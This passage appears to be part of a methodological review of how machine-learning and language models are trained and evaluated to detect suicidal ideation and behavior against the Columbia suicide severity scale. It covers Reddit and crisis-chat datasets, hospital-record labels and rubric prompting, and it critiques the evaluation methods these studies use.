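The other three labels use the scale's terms but not its levels. Ideation covers everything from a wish to be dead to a plan with intent, so the label loses the distinctions in severity that make the scale attractive. The full set of labels also forms a single ranking from Supportive up to Attempt, which the scale doesn't have. The review *Instruments to assess suicide risk* describes the scale's types of behavior as nominal, meaning that, unlike the ideation levels, they have no order. A Reddit user who attempted suicide ten years ago and now comforts strangers could plausibly be labeled either Supportive or Attempt.

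### Agreement on incomplete text

The psychiatrists' agreement averaged 0.79 between pairs and was 0.73 across all four, or 0.69 according to the 2021 follow-up. These are good figures for a psychiatric judgment, but they only show that the psychiatrists interpreted the same text in similar ways.

Agreement also depends on how the raters prepared. For *Beyond the Flag* (2026), a psychiatrist wrote a severity rubric and labeled 516 posts with it. Two colleagues then labeled posts using only the written rubric, with no practice round, because practice would have taught them the psychiatrist's own interpretation and inflated their agreement. This is a sound test of whether the rubric is clear, but it can't show whether the people who wrote the posts were at the risk levels assigned to them.

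The main criticism of the 2019 labels is that they are based on incomplete text. Researchers who later built their own Reddit dataset object that Gaur's contains only comments on other people's posts. If so, it omits the posts that users started themselves, where they are more likely to describe their own state. One set of example posts in the 2021 follow-up fits this description. It opens with "Homie" and includes "You will end up just like me", which reads like a reply to someone.

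Even with a complete posting history, a reader cannot ask about a plan that the text doesn't mention, and clinical notes have the same weakness. All four psychiatrists shared this limitation, so they could agree with each other and still be wrong.

More context seems to help. *Suicidal Comment Tree Dataset* (2025) labels Reddit users on four levels based on the Columbia scale and includes their posting history and the comment threads around their posts. Large language models distinguished and predicted the levels significantly better with the threads. The labels stayed the same, so the gain came from the added context. If the annotators also used the threads, part of the gain is unsurprising, because the models then had more of the evidence behind the labels.

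### Five labels against four

Earlier Reddit research sorted users into no, low, moderate and severe risk. *Expert, Crowdsourced, and Machine Assessment of Suicide Risk via Online Postings* (2018) introduced a dataset labeled this way, with a detailed rubric, and Zirikly, Resnik and colleagues (2019) used the four levels for a competition with 15 teams, described in *CLPsych 2019 Shared Task*. Gaur's team reported in 2019 that its five labels did better than a four-level scheme. Graded recall, which counts a prediction as a miss only if it is too low, improved by 4.2 percent, and an error measure the team called perceived risk fell by 12.5 percent.

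This result comes closest of any in this section to testing the scale, but it is weak evidence. Changing the labels also changes the correct answers, so a higher score may only mean that the new task is easier. In *Towards ordinal suicide ideation detection on social media*, Sawhney, Joshi and colleagues later trained a model on the same 500 users and tried merging Supportive and Indicator into a single no-risk class. According to fla1512 (2022), a blogger who reviewed the paper in Korean, accuracy rose, partly because there was one fewer category to confuse.

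Gaur's team also presented the separation of supportive users from suicidal ones as the main advantage of its scheme. If the gain came from that separation, it was due to a label the team invented for Reddit, not to the Columbia scale. A fairer test would be to train the same model on each set of labels and score both versions against a separate measure, such as users' own answers to the C-SSRS.

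It is also unclear whether Columbia-based labels are more reliable. *PsyGUARD* (2024), a paper on text from psychological counseling, suggests that the four-level scheme may be more subjective, but the 2018 paper reports that clinicians could apply its risk levels reliably to Reddit posts. *PsyGUARD* adopted neither scheme unchanged because it found existing schemes either too simple or too complex for its purposes.

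### Following users over time

The 2019 dataset has one label per user, although a person's state can change from week to week. For the 2021 follow-up, the same four psychiatrists labeled each post individually. The agreement of 0.88 that Gaur and colleagues report is for the best pair of psychiatrists. The average across all six pairs was 0.83, and agreement among all four was 0.76.

The team dropped 52 users labeled Indicator because the psychiatrists disagreed too much about their posts, which left 448. Dropping a disputed class makes the remaining task easier for both raters and models. Some labels must also have changed between the two studies, because the earlier one labeled about 100 of 500 users Indicator, nearly twice the number dropped, and the number labeled Behavior rose from about 75 to 99.

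The follow-up compared two non-transformer neural networks. In the time-ordered model, a recurrent network gives each post a probability for each of the four remaining labels, and a convolutional network turns the sequence of probabilities into a label for the user. The pooled model joins all of a user's posts regardless of date and classifies them as a single text.

| Label | Precision, time-ordered | Recall, time-ordered | Precision, pooled | Recall, pooled |
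|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supportive | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| Ideation | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Behavior | 0.78 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Attempt | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The time-ordered model did better on supportive users and those with ideation, while the pooled model found more of the users with suicidal behavior or attempts. Gaur and colleagues explain that users in the more severe groups repeated much the same phrases throughout, so the order of their posts added little. Labeling users with suicidal behavior as supportive would be the most dangerous kind of error in a screening tool, and the time-ordered model did this for 42 percent of them, compared with 20 percent for the pooled model.

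The experiment does not isolate the effect of time, because the time-ordered model also had a different architecture and learned from labels on individual posts. Running the same model on each user's posts in shuffled order would show how much the order contributes.

Some errors involve the boundary between thoughts and acts. Gaur and colleagues describe false positives in which users wrote in the future tense about buying a gun, and the model raised their ideation to a more severe category. On the Columbia scale, an intention to act is still ideation, and it becomes preparatory behavior only when the person takes a step toward carrying it out. A dataset that puts all ideation into one class gives a model few examples to learn this boundary from.

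### Training on ordered levels

Ordinary cross-entropy treats all wrong answers alike. If a user's correct label is Ideation, the loss depends only on the probability the model gives to Ideation, not on whether the rest goes to the neighboring Behavior or to Supportive and Attempt at the far ends. Sawhney, Joshi and colleagues designed their model, SISMO, to account for the distance between severity levels.

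SISMO uses Longformer to turn each post into a vector. A bidirectional recurrent network processes the vectors in date order, and an attention layer gives more weight to the most relevant posts. A softmax layer then outputs a probability for each of the five labels.

SISMO changes the training target for those probabilities. Ordinary training uses a target of 1 for the correct label and 0 for the others. SISMO's target for each level is proportional to exp(−α × distance), where distance is the number of steps from the correct level and α controls how fast the target falls as distance increases.

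Suppose the correct level is Ideation, the middle one, and α is 1. The distances are 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2, which give exponentials of 0.14, 0.37, 1, 0.37 and 0.14. Dividing each by their sum, 2.01, gives the first row of the table.

| Correct level | α | Supportive | Indicator | Ideation | Behavior | Attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideation | 1 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Ideation | 1.8 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
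| Attempt | 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.64 |

The loss is the cross-entropy between this target and the model's probabilities. For example, two predictions for a user labeled Ideation might both give that level 0.30. One gives 0.55 to Behavior and the other gives 0.55 to Attempt, and both give 0.05 to each remaining level. Ordinary cross-entropy is 1.20 for both. With the soft target for α = 1, the losses are 1.66 and 1.94, so the more distant mistake has the higher loss.

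When α is 0, every level has a target of 0.20, so the model learns nothing from the label. A very large α makes the target almost the same as in ordinary training. According to the blog review, the team tried values from 0 to 3 and got the best results at about 1.8, which is also the default on the team's code page, *sismo wsdm*.

The formula assumes that adjacent severity levels are equally far apart and that rating a user too high is as bad as rating them too low. But a clinic might accept several false alarms to avoid one missed attempt. The Reddit team also devised these ordered levels itself, so an improvement from ordinal training would not be evidence for the Columbia scale's ordering.

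Sawhney, Neerkaje and Gaur report a graded F1 of 0.64 for SISMO, compared with 0.60 for ContextBERT, an earlier BERT-based model, and 0.59 for a convolutional network like the one Gaur's team had used. All three used the same users and labels, so none of the gain comes from the scale. But SISMO differed from ContextBERT in its encoder and network as well as its loss. The capacity of SISMO's encoder, Longformer, for long text hardly matters for posts that average 73 tokens, but a different pretrained encoder can change the score by itself. The tests of α are better evidence that softer targets help, because they kept the encoder and network the same. They don't show that the order of the levels is the reason, since softening the targets in any way can reduce overfitting. Repeating the training with the levels in scrambled order would test whether the order matters.

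The metric can't settle it, because despite its name, graded F1 ignores how far off a prediction is. Graded recall is the number of correct predictions divided by the correct ones plus those that are too low, and graded precision does the same with those that are too high. Every wrong prediction is one or the other. If A is the accuracy, the harmonic mean works out as

graded F1 = 2A / (1 + A)

A mistake of one level therefore counts as much as a mistake of four. By this formula, SISMO's score of 0.64 corresponds to labeling about 47 percent of users correctly, and ContextBERT's 0.60 to about 43 percent. Labeling every user Ideation would be correct for 34 percent of them and score 0.51.

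*Hierarchical Dual-Head Model for Suicide Risk Assessment via MentalRoBERTa* (2025) uses two output heads because the risk levels are both ranked and distinct categories. It omits the Supportive label and uses the other four.

### A model that can withhold its answer

When a model is right about half the time, it would help to know which of its predictions are correct. Sawhney, Neerkaje and Gaur built SASI, a model that can decline to classify a user and refer the case to a human expert. Like SISMO, it has a BERT encoder, a recurrent network and an attention layer, but it adds an output, g, for "refrain".

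The training loss treats each prediction as a bet in which the model divides its stake among the five severity levels and a reserve, g. The loss is −ln(r × p + g), where p is the share on the correct level and r is the payoff for being right. In an invented example with r = 2, a model that puts 0.1 on the correct level and 0.1 in reserve has a loss of −ln(0.3), or 1.20. With 0.7 in reserve instead, the loss falls to −ln(0.9), or 0.11. But a large reserve raises the loss when the model could have been right: the loss is −0.53 with 0.8 on the correct level and 0.1 in reserve, compared with −0.10 for 0.2 and 0.7. The model therefore learns to put more in reserve for users like those it tends to get wrong. After training, the team sets a cut-off on g that determines the share of users for whom the model withholds a prediction.

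The abstract reports that SASI refrains from 83 percent of incorrect predictions, but the paper's formula defines that figure as the share of withheld predictions that would have been wrong. The model withheld predictions for 15 percent of users. When it had to classify everyone, it was right on 48 percent. For 100 users, the approximate counts are as follows:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
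| Withheld | 3 | 12 | 15 |
| Classified | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

SASI thus withheld about a quarter of its wrong predictions (12 of 52), along with about 3 of its 48 correct ones. Withholding predictions for 15 users at random would have caught about 8 errors, so the mechanism works better than chance. But the model would still output 40 wrong labels and present them as confident predictions. Sawhney, Neerkaje and Gaur acknowledge that it could confidently give a high-risk user a low rating.

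When SASI withholds its predictions for half of all users, 65 percent of the withheld predictions are wrong, so experts would have to review 17 or 18 correct predictions per 100 users. The accuracy of the remaining predictions is unclear because the published figures for this setting are inconsistent. The graded F1 of 0.70 implies that about 54 percent of the remaining predictions are correct, while a separate measure in the same table implies 46 percent.

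SASI's F1 rises from 0.66 with every user classified to 0.67 with predictions withheld for 15 percent of users. The paper compares both figures with SISMO's 0.64, but SISMO had to classify everyone, including the difficult cases. A fairer comparison would let SISMO withhold predictions for the 15 percent of users for whom its highest probability was lowest. With every user classified, SASI still scored slightly higher than SISMO using plain BERT and no ordered targets, so the ordinal loss is evidently not necessary for a score at this level.

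### German crisis chats

A crisis chat resembles an interview more than a Reddit comment does, because a counselor can ask about plans and intent. In *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, Thomas, Lucht and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on conversations that users aged 14 to 25 had with krisenchat, a German text service for young people.

Three raters practiced together on 50 other conversations, then used the C-SSRS to rate the study's sessions independently and agreed on a final rating for each. The team merged the scale's categories into two. "Suicidal ideation" covers the first two levels, a wish to be dead and non-specific thoughts of suicide. "Advanced suicidal engagement" covers everything from thinking about a method to making an attempt. A third class covers sessions that were not suicidal. These labels preserve a distinction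 within ideation that the Reddit labels lose, but they group patients who have thought about a method with those who have made an attempt.

The dataset has 1,348 sessions, 1,011 for training and 337 for testing. XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, turns each message into a vector, and a recurrent network processes the sequence. The comparison model also uses a recurrent network, but it starts from German word vectors that do not change with context.

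| Measure | Transformer | Word vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| Average AUROC | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| F1, not suicidal | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| F1, suicidal ideation | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| F1, advanced engagement | 0.71 | 0.39 |

Both models were trained on the same Columbia-based labels, so the difference between them comes from the pretrained encoder and the rest of the architecture, not the scale. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the difference may be overstated, because they put less work into preparing features for the word-vector model.

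Other choices probably made both models look better than they would in use. The team excluded sessions too short to assess, and reviewed the non-suicidal sessions by hand to replace any that mentioned suicidal thoughts or severe self-harm. This removed many difficult cases. The team also used test accuracy to decide when to stop training, so the test sessions were not fully independent of the model.

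To balance the classes, the researchers duplicated sessions from the rarer ones, which increased the test set from 337 sessions to 420. Precision would be different in a real service, where most sessions are not about suicide. The researchers say the transformer's probabilities also need recalibration before clinical use.

Because the test set has 140 sessions per class, the published precision and recall can be used to estimate the transformer's errors. They imply that it recognized all 140 non-suicidal sessions and mistook only about 4 of the 280 suicidal ones for non-suicidal. It correctly labeled 192 of the 280 as either ideation or advanced engagement, or 69 percent, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing between those two categories. Nearly all its errors, about 84, were confusions between them.

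This confusion may be partly due to gaps in the model's input. The team defined a session as all the messages from a single person, which seems to leave out the counselor's questions. In an invented example in the paper, the young person writes that they have no specific plan, apparently in answer to a question that isn't shown. Technical limits also cut some sessions short. The text that was cut could easily have included a clear answer about a plan or a method, which separates the two categories.

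## Labels taken from hospital records

People labeled the Reddit and crisis-chat text by reading it. Hospital records already contain information that can serve as labels. Clinicians and billing staff assign diagnosis codes, and in many emergency departments a nurse enters the patient's answers to the Columbia screener. A hospital can also write rules that label the notes automatically, or pay experts to read and label the charts.

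| Source of labels | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes | Almost none | Many real cases have no code |
| Hand-written rules run over the notes | Expert time to write the rules, then almost nothing per note | The rules miss unlisted phrases and misread negation and history |
| Expert chart review | Months or years of reading | Reviewers know only what the clinician wrote down |
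| Recorded C-SSRS answers | Almost none where staff already screen | Some patients deny their thoughts, and staff don't screen everyone |

Researchers call training on cheap, imperfect labels weak supervision. Whether it works depends less on how many labels are wrong than on which ones.

Suppose clinicians code a share c of real cases, whatever the note's wording, and there are no false codes. A well-fitted model trained on the codes will then output c × p, where p is the true probability that a note with certain wording records ideation. If c is 0.1, a note that certainly records ideation scores only 0.1, so the model flags nothing at a cut-off of 0.5. A lower cut-off solves this problem because the notes are still ranked in the right order.

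The scores may not rank notes by p when c differs between groups of patients. Suppose clinicians code ideation for 15 percent of the girls who have it and 5 percent of the boys who do. A boy's note with p = 0.9 then scores 0.045 and a girl's note with p = 0.4 scores 0.06, so the model ranks the less certain case higher. Training on more notes won't fix this, and testing against the codes won't reveal it, because the test labels have the same bias.

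### Training on codes

The clearest example of training on codes concerns self-harm, not ideation. In *Automated detection and prediction of suicidal behavior from clinical notes*, Bunnell, Tsalatsanis and colleagues took 1,538 patients from a Florida university and its hospital who had a code for a suicide attempt or intentional self-harm, and matched them with 3,012 patients without one. They joined each patient's notes from within 24 hours of the coded event into a single text, using the most recent contact instead for patients without a code.

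Their main model was a convolutional network, which slides small filters over three to five words at a time and keeps each filter's strongest response. They trained it on events from 2015 to 2019 and tested it on later ones, where it reached an AUROC of 0.99 and an F1 of 0.94. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, reached 0.98 and 0.92 using only word counts.

These scores measure agreement with the codes, which had a precision of only 0.80 in the team's chart review. If the test patients were similar, a perfect detector of documented self-harm would not flag about a fifth of the coded patients, and its F1 against the codes would be only about 0.88. The network scored 0.94, so it must have flagged many coded patients for reasons other than documented self-harm.

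Some of those patients may have had suicidal thoughts without harming themselves. The network may also have learned to recognize an emergency. Coded patients averaged 11.6 notes each, most often from the emergency department, while the others averaged about two, most often routine progress notes. Comparing coded patients with emergency patients who had not harmed themselves would have been a harder and more useful test.

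Joining the notes avoided a common problem that arises because codes are assigned to visits, not individual notes. *Identifying suicide documentation in clinical notes through zero-shot learning*, a 2023 study of veterans' records, gives the example of a note about a patient's fluid intake. The visit may have a suicide-related code, but a model that learns to label this note positive is learning a false association.

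### Labels written by rules

Marika Cusick and co-workers at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York trained a similar network in 2021 to detect current suicidal ideation. They used codes to help choose patients, but the training labels came from rules. *Portability of natural language processing methods to detect suicidality from clinical text* (Cusick, Velupillai and colleagues, 2022) describes these rules. The program searches for "suicidal", "suicide", "suicidality" and "SI", then checks the surrounding text for 108 expressions that can cancel a match because they indicate negation, past time, a condition or an unrelated use. If any match remains, the note counts as current ideation.

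For the test, two investigators labeled 837 notes by hand. Every note contained at least one of the search terms, but only 134 (16 percent) recorded current ideation. The notes came from 30 patients with a diagnosis of depression or a prescription for an antidepressant. Ten of the patients had an ideation code, and the other 20 each had at least ten notes with a suicide-related term.

Bunnell and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.96 for the network, and the study of veterans' records gives its precision as 0.81 and its recall as 0.83. It therefore found about 111 of the 134 positive notes and raised about 26 false alarms, for an accuracy of 94 percent. These counts imply a macro F1 of about 0.89. The rules that had labeled its training data scored 0.87 on the same notes, so the network was barely better. The notes came from only 30 patients, and notes from the same patient tend to be similar,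 so a difference of 0.02 could easily be due to chance.

A network trained this way can in principle learn phrases that its rules don't include. Notes that contain "suicidal" may also contain "hopeless" or "no reason to go on", and the network can learn to recognize these phrases in notes without any of the four search terms. All 837 test notes contained a search term, so the test couldn't show whether the network had learned to do this.

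Neither this network nor the Florida one is a transformer, but a transformer trained on the same labels would have the same problems. It might even reproduce the label errors more closely, since a more capable model can learn exactly how the coders or rules assign labels.

### How far down a ranked list to trust

Weak labels can also help a team decide how many patients to accept from a text search. Bejan, Ripperger and colleagues, in *Improving ascertainment of suicidal ideation and suicide attempt with natural language processing*, did this with more than 200 million notes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center. For ideation, the method had five steps:

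1. They trained word2vec, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, on 10 million notes. Starting from "suicide" and "suicidal", they looked for words with similar vectors and used them to write search phrases such as "wanting to end his life".
2. They joined each patient's notes into one document and scored its similarity to the search phrases. Each phrase had a weight of tf × log(N / df), where tf is how often it appears in the patient's notes, N is the number of patients and df is the number whose notes contain it. Frequent use raises the weight, and a phrase found in many patients' notes counts for less.
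3. They ranked the 187,047 patients whose notes contained a search phrase. Removing those for whom every mention was negated left 93,690.
4. They labeled each patient as a case or a non-case. A chart review or a yes-or-no psychiatric form settled the label where one existed. For everyone else, they drew the label at random, with a probability that fell from 1 at the top of the list to 0 at the bottom. A diagnosis code could raise this probability.
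5. They took as many patients from the top of the list as they could while keeping 90 percent of the labels positive.

With the text ranking alone, the last step yielded 980 patients. Using codes as well raised the number to 1,321.

Reviewers read the charts of the 200 highest-ranked patients and confirmed ideation in 98.5 percent. These were the easiest patients on the list, and 170 of them already had a code. Among the 30 without one, reviewers confirmed ideation in 27, or 90 percent. The abstract also gives an AUROC of 98.6, but the results section labels that figure the area under the precision-recall curve. For suicide attempts, the precision in the top 200 was 96.5 percent.

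Below the top 200, the 90 percent figure is partly an assumption. If the probability in step 4 falls evenly, a patient at rank 1,321 with no review or form has at least a 98.6 percent chance of a positive label. Nearly all of the 132 or so negative labels must then belong to patients who had a review or a form. At most 694 of the 1,321 patients had either one, so at least 18 percent of that group were non-cases. That group wasn't a random sample, and a "no" on a form doesn't rule out ideation on another date, but the real precision may well be below 90 percent.

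Bejan and colleagues also reviewed 200 randomly chosen patients with an ideation code and 200 with an attempt code, and confirmed 96 percent of the first group and 85 percent of the second. Because of this review, the Vanderbilt team added every coded patient to its final group of 22,218 people with ideation. This step added about 70 percent of the group. The text ranking had supplied the first 1,209 patients, and the others came from charts and forms. Codes are useful for a hospital that wants a large group of reliable cases, even though they miss many cases.

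### What a gain over codes measures

*A Natural Language Processing Pipeline based on the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (Lepow et al., 2024) describes an algorithm that uses categories from the Columbia scale to separate ideation from suicidal behavior and attempts. Experts designed it at Weill Cornell and Mount Sinai. Lepow and co-authors tested it at both institutions and at the University of Utah, using notes that experts had annotated by hand. F1 scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.97. The algorithm detected ideation almost 10 times as often as diagnosis codes did, and suicidal behavior almost 30 times as often. It also detected almost all the cases that had a code.

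*Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) cites this study as an example of transformer models "like BERT and GPT", and adds that some such models have used scales like the C-SSRS to improve accuracy. The study's abstract supports neither point. It mentions no transformer or training, only an algorithm with parameters defined by the scale. The algorithm is most likely a set of hand-written rules, though the abstract doesn't use the term "rule-based".

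The comparison with codes can't show that the Columbia scale improved accuracy, because the comparison mostly measures how rarely clinicians use the codes. Suppose 1,000 patients have suicidal ideation, 90 of them have a code for it, and every code is correct. The table shows how many patients three hypothetical text tools would flag.

| Recall of the text tool | Precision of the text tool | Patients flagged | Ratio to codes |
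|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 889 | 9.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 11.1 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1,333 | 14.8 |

The least precise tool has the highest ratio, because false alarms count as extra detections. The F1 scores suggest that the real pipeline was fairly precise, but they don't show what the scale contributed to its precision.

Searches that don't use the scale also find many patients without a code. On the Vanderbilt list for ideation, only one patient in eight had a code for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. *Screening pregnant women for suicidal behavior in electronic medical records* (2018) examined 5,282 women with no such code and found a suicide-related term in the notes of 1,120 (21 percent). Many of these mentions must be denials or family history, so neither figure is a count of real cases. But a team searching the notes with any reasonable list of terms could expect to find far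 more ideation than the codes record.

The scale may have increased the count of suicidal behavior by defining it more broadly. Its behavior section includes preparatory acts and aborted attempts, which have no specific ICD code. Notes also mention attempts from years ago that were treated at another hospital. Either the broader definition or these older attempts could explain why the ratio was three times as high for behavior as for ideation, even though Anderson and co-workers had found that attempts were better coded than ideation in primary care.

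A team could measure the scale's contribution by running the same pipeline once with Columbia definitions and once with an ordinary list of suicide-related terms, then scoring both against the same chart reviews.

### Expert review of 3,828 emergency visits

For *Detecting Pediatric Emergency Service Use for Suicide and Self-Harm*, two trained annotators reviewed 3,828 visits to emergency departments in Southern California by patients aged 6 to 17. The visits took place between 2017 and 2019 and produced 28,861 notes. The annotation took more than two years, from June 2022 to October 2024.

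The annotators used a modified version of C-CASA, the Columbia algorithm for classifying recorded events. They agreed on whether a visit involved suicidal or self-injurious thoughts or behavior in 96.5 percent of cases (kappa 0.93). Two child psychiatrists reviewed the disagreements. There were 1,760 positive visits, including 1,014 with ideation.

The team trained and tested random forests on the 3,104 visits it had not used to develop its text methods. It tried ten sets of inputs, eight of which are in the table. "Chief concern" is the recorded reason for the visit, and "all coded data" also includes medication, laboratory tests, earlier visits and what happened to the patient afterwards.

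| Input to the random forest | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis codes for suicide or self-harm, and chief concern | 0.865 |
| The same, plus C-SSRS screening | 0.935 |
| The same as the first row, plus psychiatric diagnoses | 0.934 |
| All coded data | 0.965 |
| Notes, scored by Llama | 0.962 |
| Notes, scored by a small medical language model | 0.970 |
| All coded data and Llama scores | 0.977 |
| All coded data and medical-model scores | 0.970 |

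Adding the C-SSRS answers to the codes and chief concern cut the share of wrongly ranked pairs from 13.5 to 6.5 percent. This is the most direct evidence in this literature that they help a classifier when recorded. But adding psychiatric diagnoses instead helped just as much, so the benefit may not be specific to the scale. None of the ten sets added the C-SSRS answers to the notes alone, so the study doesn't show whether the answers add anything a model couldn't get from the text.

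Many answers are missing because the screener lets nurses skip questions. The team gave each question a separate variable to mark a missing answer, so the forest could learn from which questions the nurse had asked as well as from the patient's answers.

The reference labels make every kind of coded data look somewhat better than it is. The annotators read the coded fields along with the notes, so a "yes" on the screener could affect their label, and the forest then used the same "yes" to predict that label. To avoid this, annotators would have to label the visits without seeing the fields under test.

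The AUROC values in the table also cover suicidal thoughts, attempts and self-injury together. *Electronic Health Record Phenotyping of Pediatric Suicide-Related Emergency Department Visits* (2024) tested how well coded data could identify each type. For ideation, the AUROC was 0.733 with codes and chief concern, and 0.868 with further coded data from the visit. The corresponding values in the table are much higher, at 0.865 and 0.965, so separating ideation from the other types appears to be considerably harder than recognizing that a visit was related to suicide or self-harm.

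Careful annotation cannot remove some limits of chart review. Garg and colleagues point out that clinicians ask about suicide in different ways, and that some questions may invite a denial. An annotator who reads "denies suicidal ideation" can't tell how the clinician phrased the question.

### Which children the codes miss

Codes and chief concern worked much better for girls, with an AUROC of 0.902, than for boys, with 0.817. Age made no difference among girls, but among boys the AUROC was 0.847 for adolescents and 0.753 for those aged 6 to 12. The next table compares the weakest and strongest sets of inputs for several groups.

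| Group | Codes and chief concern | All coded data and Llama scores |
|---|---|---|
| Hispanic boys, 6–12 | 0.684 | 0.965 |
| Black boys, 6–12 | 0.754 | 0.959 |
| Intellectual disability | 0.568 | 0.933 |
| Autism | 0.736 | 0.936 |
| Disruptive or impulse-control disorder | 0.703 | 0.858 |
| Psychotic disorder | 0.718 | 0.867 |
| Depressive disorder | 0.896 | 0.963 |

The codes were hardly better than chance for children with an intellectual disability, although the sample included only 66 such children, and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.41 to 0.73. The Los Angeles team suggests that younger and neurodivergent children often arrive with aggressive or disruptive behavior and don't mention suicidal thoughts at first. Clinicians may then code the visit as a behavioral problem, while the notes describe what the child later said.

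The 2024 study similarly found that younger children, boys, and Black and Hispanic patients were less likely than others to get a suicide-related code or chief concern when their visit called for one. Here, c differs between groups. A model trained on these codes would learn to give boys lower scores than girls with equally clear notes, and a test against the codes would count many of the boys it missed as correct negatives.

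Combining the notes with all the coded data reduced the gap between the highest and lowest AUROC across 20 demographic groups from 0.285 to 0.100. The AUROC was still clearly lower for children with psychotic or disruptive disorders than for those with depression. The team used a cut-off of 0.5 for everyone and did not check calibration, so the model could have similar AUROCs for two groups and still miss a larger share of cases in one of them.

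### Columbia answers as labels

A hospital that already uses the Columbia screener has many severity labels at no extra cost. These labels are more informative than a code because they come from the patient and apply to a stated period. However, no team appears to have published a study of a transformer trained on clinical notes to predict the C-SSRS answers recorded by clinicians.

In the closest equivalent, *Use of ecological momentary assessment via wearable devices*, trained staff interviewed psychiatric inpatients with the full C-SSRS at admission and then about once a week. A model predicted each later score from the devices' sleep and activity data and baseline information, including the admission score. Most of the later scores were 0, so the team merged all higher scores into one class. Screening answers from a general hospital would probably be just as unbalanced, and the training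 data might include very few examples of the highest levels.

The yes-or-no psychiatric forms at Vanderbilt also resemble the C-SSRS, although Bejan and colleagues do not identify them as such. They treated the forms as certain after comparing ten with the full charts and finding no disagreement. If 20 percent of the forms were wrong, a sample this small would still have about a one-in-nine chance of containing no errors.

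Recorded answers also contain errors. A patient may deny suicidal thoughts to a triage nurse and describe them to a psychiatrist two hours later. The label is then 0 even though the psychiatrist's note records suicidal thoughts, so training penalizes the model for interpreting the note correctly. Bejan and colleagues say that many centers, including their own, do not screen every patient outside the emergency department, so a model trained on screened patients may not work well for unscreened patients.

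Another problem is that a note may repeat the screening result the model is trained to predict. Record software can copy the result into the note, or the clinician may write something like "C-SSRS positive for intent, high risk". The model then only has to find and copy that sentence. Suppose 60 percent of notes repeat the result, and the model is right on all of them but on only 70 percent of the others. Its overall accuracy is 88 percent (0.6 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.70). The hospital does not need the model for the first group, because it already has those results in a coded field. On notes from patients who were not screened, accuracy would probably be closer to 70 percent.

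Deleting the copied result from the note solves only part of the problem. A clinician who knows the patient screened positive asks more questions and writes more about suicide, and may order constant observation. The model can use any of these signs to predict the label without interpreting what the patient said. A cleaner test would use notes written before the screening, or by a clinician who had not seen the result.

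## Giving the Columbia scale to a model as instructions

With rubric prompting, a team can use the Columbia scale without labeling any training notes. The team puts the scale's questions or level definitions into a generative model's prompt, and the model assigns a level to each text. The model has the same written criteria as an interviewer, but it has to find the answers in a text whose writer may never have asked those questions.

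### Six questions and one short note

A short invented prompt, based on the six-question screener, could look like this:

> Read the note. Answer each question "yes", "no" or "not stated", and quote the words you relied on. Questions 1 to 5 cover the past month.
>
> 1. Has the patient wished to be dead or not to wake up?
> 2. Has the patient had thoughts of killing themselves?
> 3. Have they thought about how they might do it?
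> 4. Have they had some intention of acting on the thoughts?
> 5. Have they worked out the details, and do they intend to carry out the plan?
> 6. Have they ever done anything, or prepared to do anything, to end their life?
>
> The level is the highest question number from 1 to 5 answered "yes", or 0 if there is none. Report question 6 separately.

Suppose the note reads, "Tearful. Says she can't carry on like this. Thinks about taking an overdose most nights. Sister is looking after her tablets."

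| Question | Evidence in the note | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Wish to be dead | "Can't carry on like this" could mean exhaustion | Not stated |
| 2. Thoughts of killing herself | She thinks about an overdose, presumably in order to die | Probably yes |
| 3. Method | An overdose | Yes |
| 4. Some intent | None | Not stated |
| 5. Plan with intent | None ("most nights" is when she has the thoughts) | Not stated |
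| 6. Act or preparation | The sister may have stepped in after an attempt, or as a precaution | Not stated |

The rule at the end of the prompt puts this patient at level 3. But the note has no answer to questions 4 and 5, so she could be at level 3, 4 or 5. In an emergency department, level 3 means moderate risk and levels 4 and 5 mean high risk, so the rule could put a high-risk patient in the moderate category.

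The scale's own example of level 3 is clearer. Greenspace Health's *C SSRS Assessment* (2025), a hosted copy of the screener, illustrates question 3 with a person who has thought about an overdose but never made a specific plan, and who says "I would never go through with it". That person has ruled out levels 4 and 5, unlike the patient in the invented note.

A prompt can name the scale without including its definitions. *TrustMH-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for language models in mental health, tells the model to rate Reddit users on the C-SSRS but supplies the definitions used for the Reddit labels. Those definitions count active planning and a history of psychiatric hospitalization as suicidal behavior, which the Columbia scale does not.

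### Five models on r/SuicideWatch posts

*Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale* (Patil, Tao and Gedhu, 2025) is the most direct test of the scale as a prompt. It tested five generative models on about 1,200 posts from r/SuicideWatch, all shorter than 128 words. The prompt listed the six screener questions as severity levels 1 to 6, with 0 for posts unrelated to suicide. For each question, the model had to write its reasoning or "N/A".

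A team of psychologists and two trained C-SSRS assessors labeled the posts from 0 to 6 and settled each label by majority vote. Their agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.82. As a baseline, the researchers trained a support vector machine (SVM), an older type of classifier. The last column of the table, calculated from the published figures, shows the model's average error, in levels, on the posts it mislabeled.

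| Model | Accuracy | Weighted kappa | Average size of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.73 | 0.88 | 1.7 levels |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 0.73 | 0.87 | 1.8 |
| Mistral's Pixtral Large | 0.71 | 0.88 | 1.5 |
| Llama | 0.66 | 0.84 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.83 | 1.6 |
| SVM | 0.56 | 0.65 | 2.0 |

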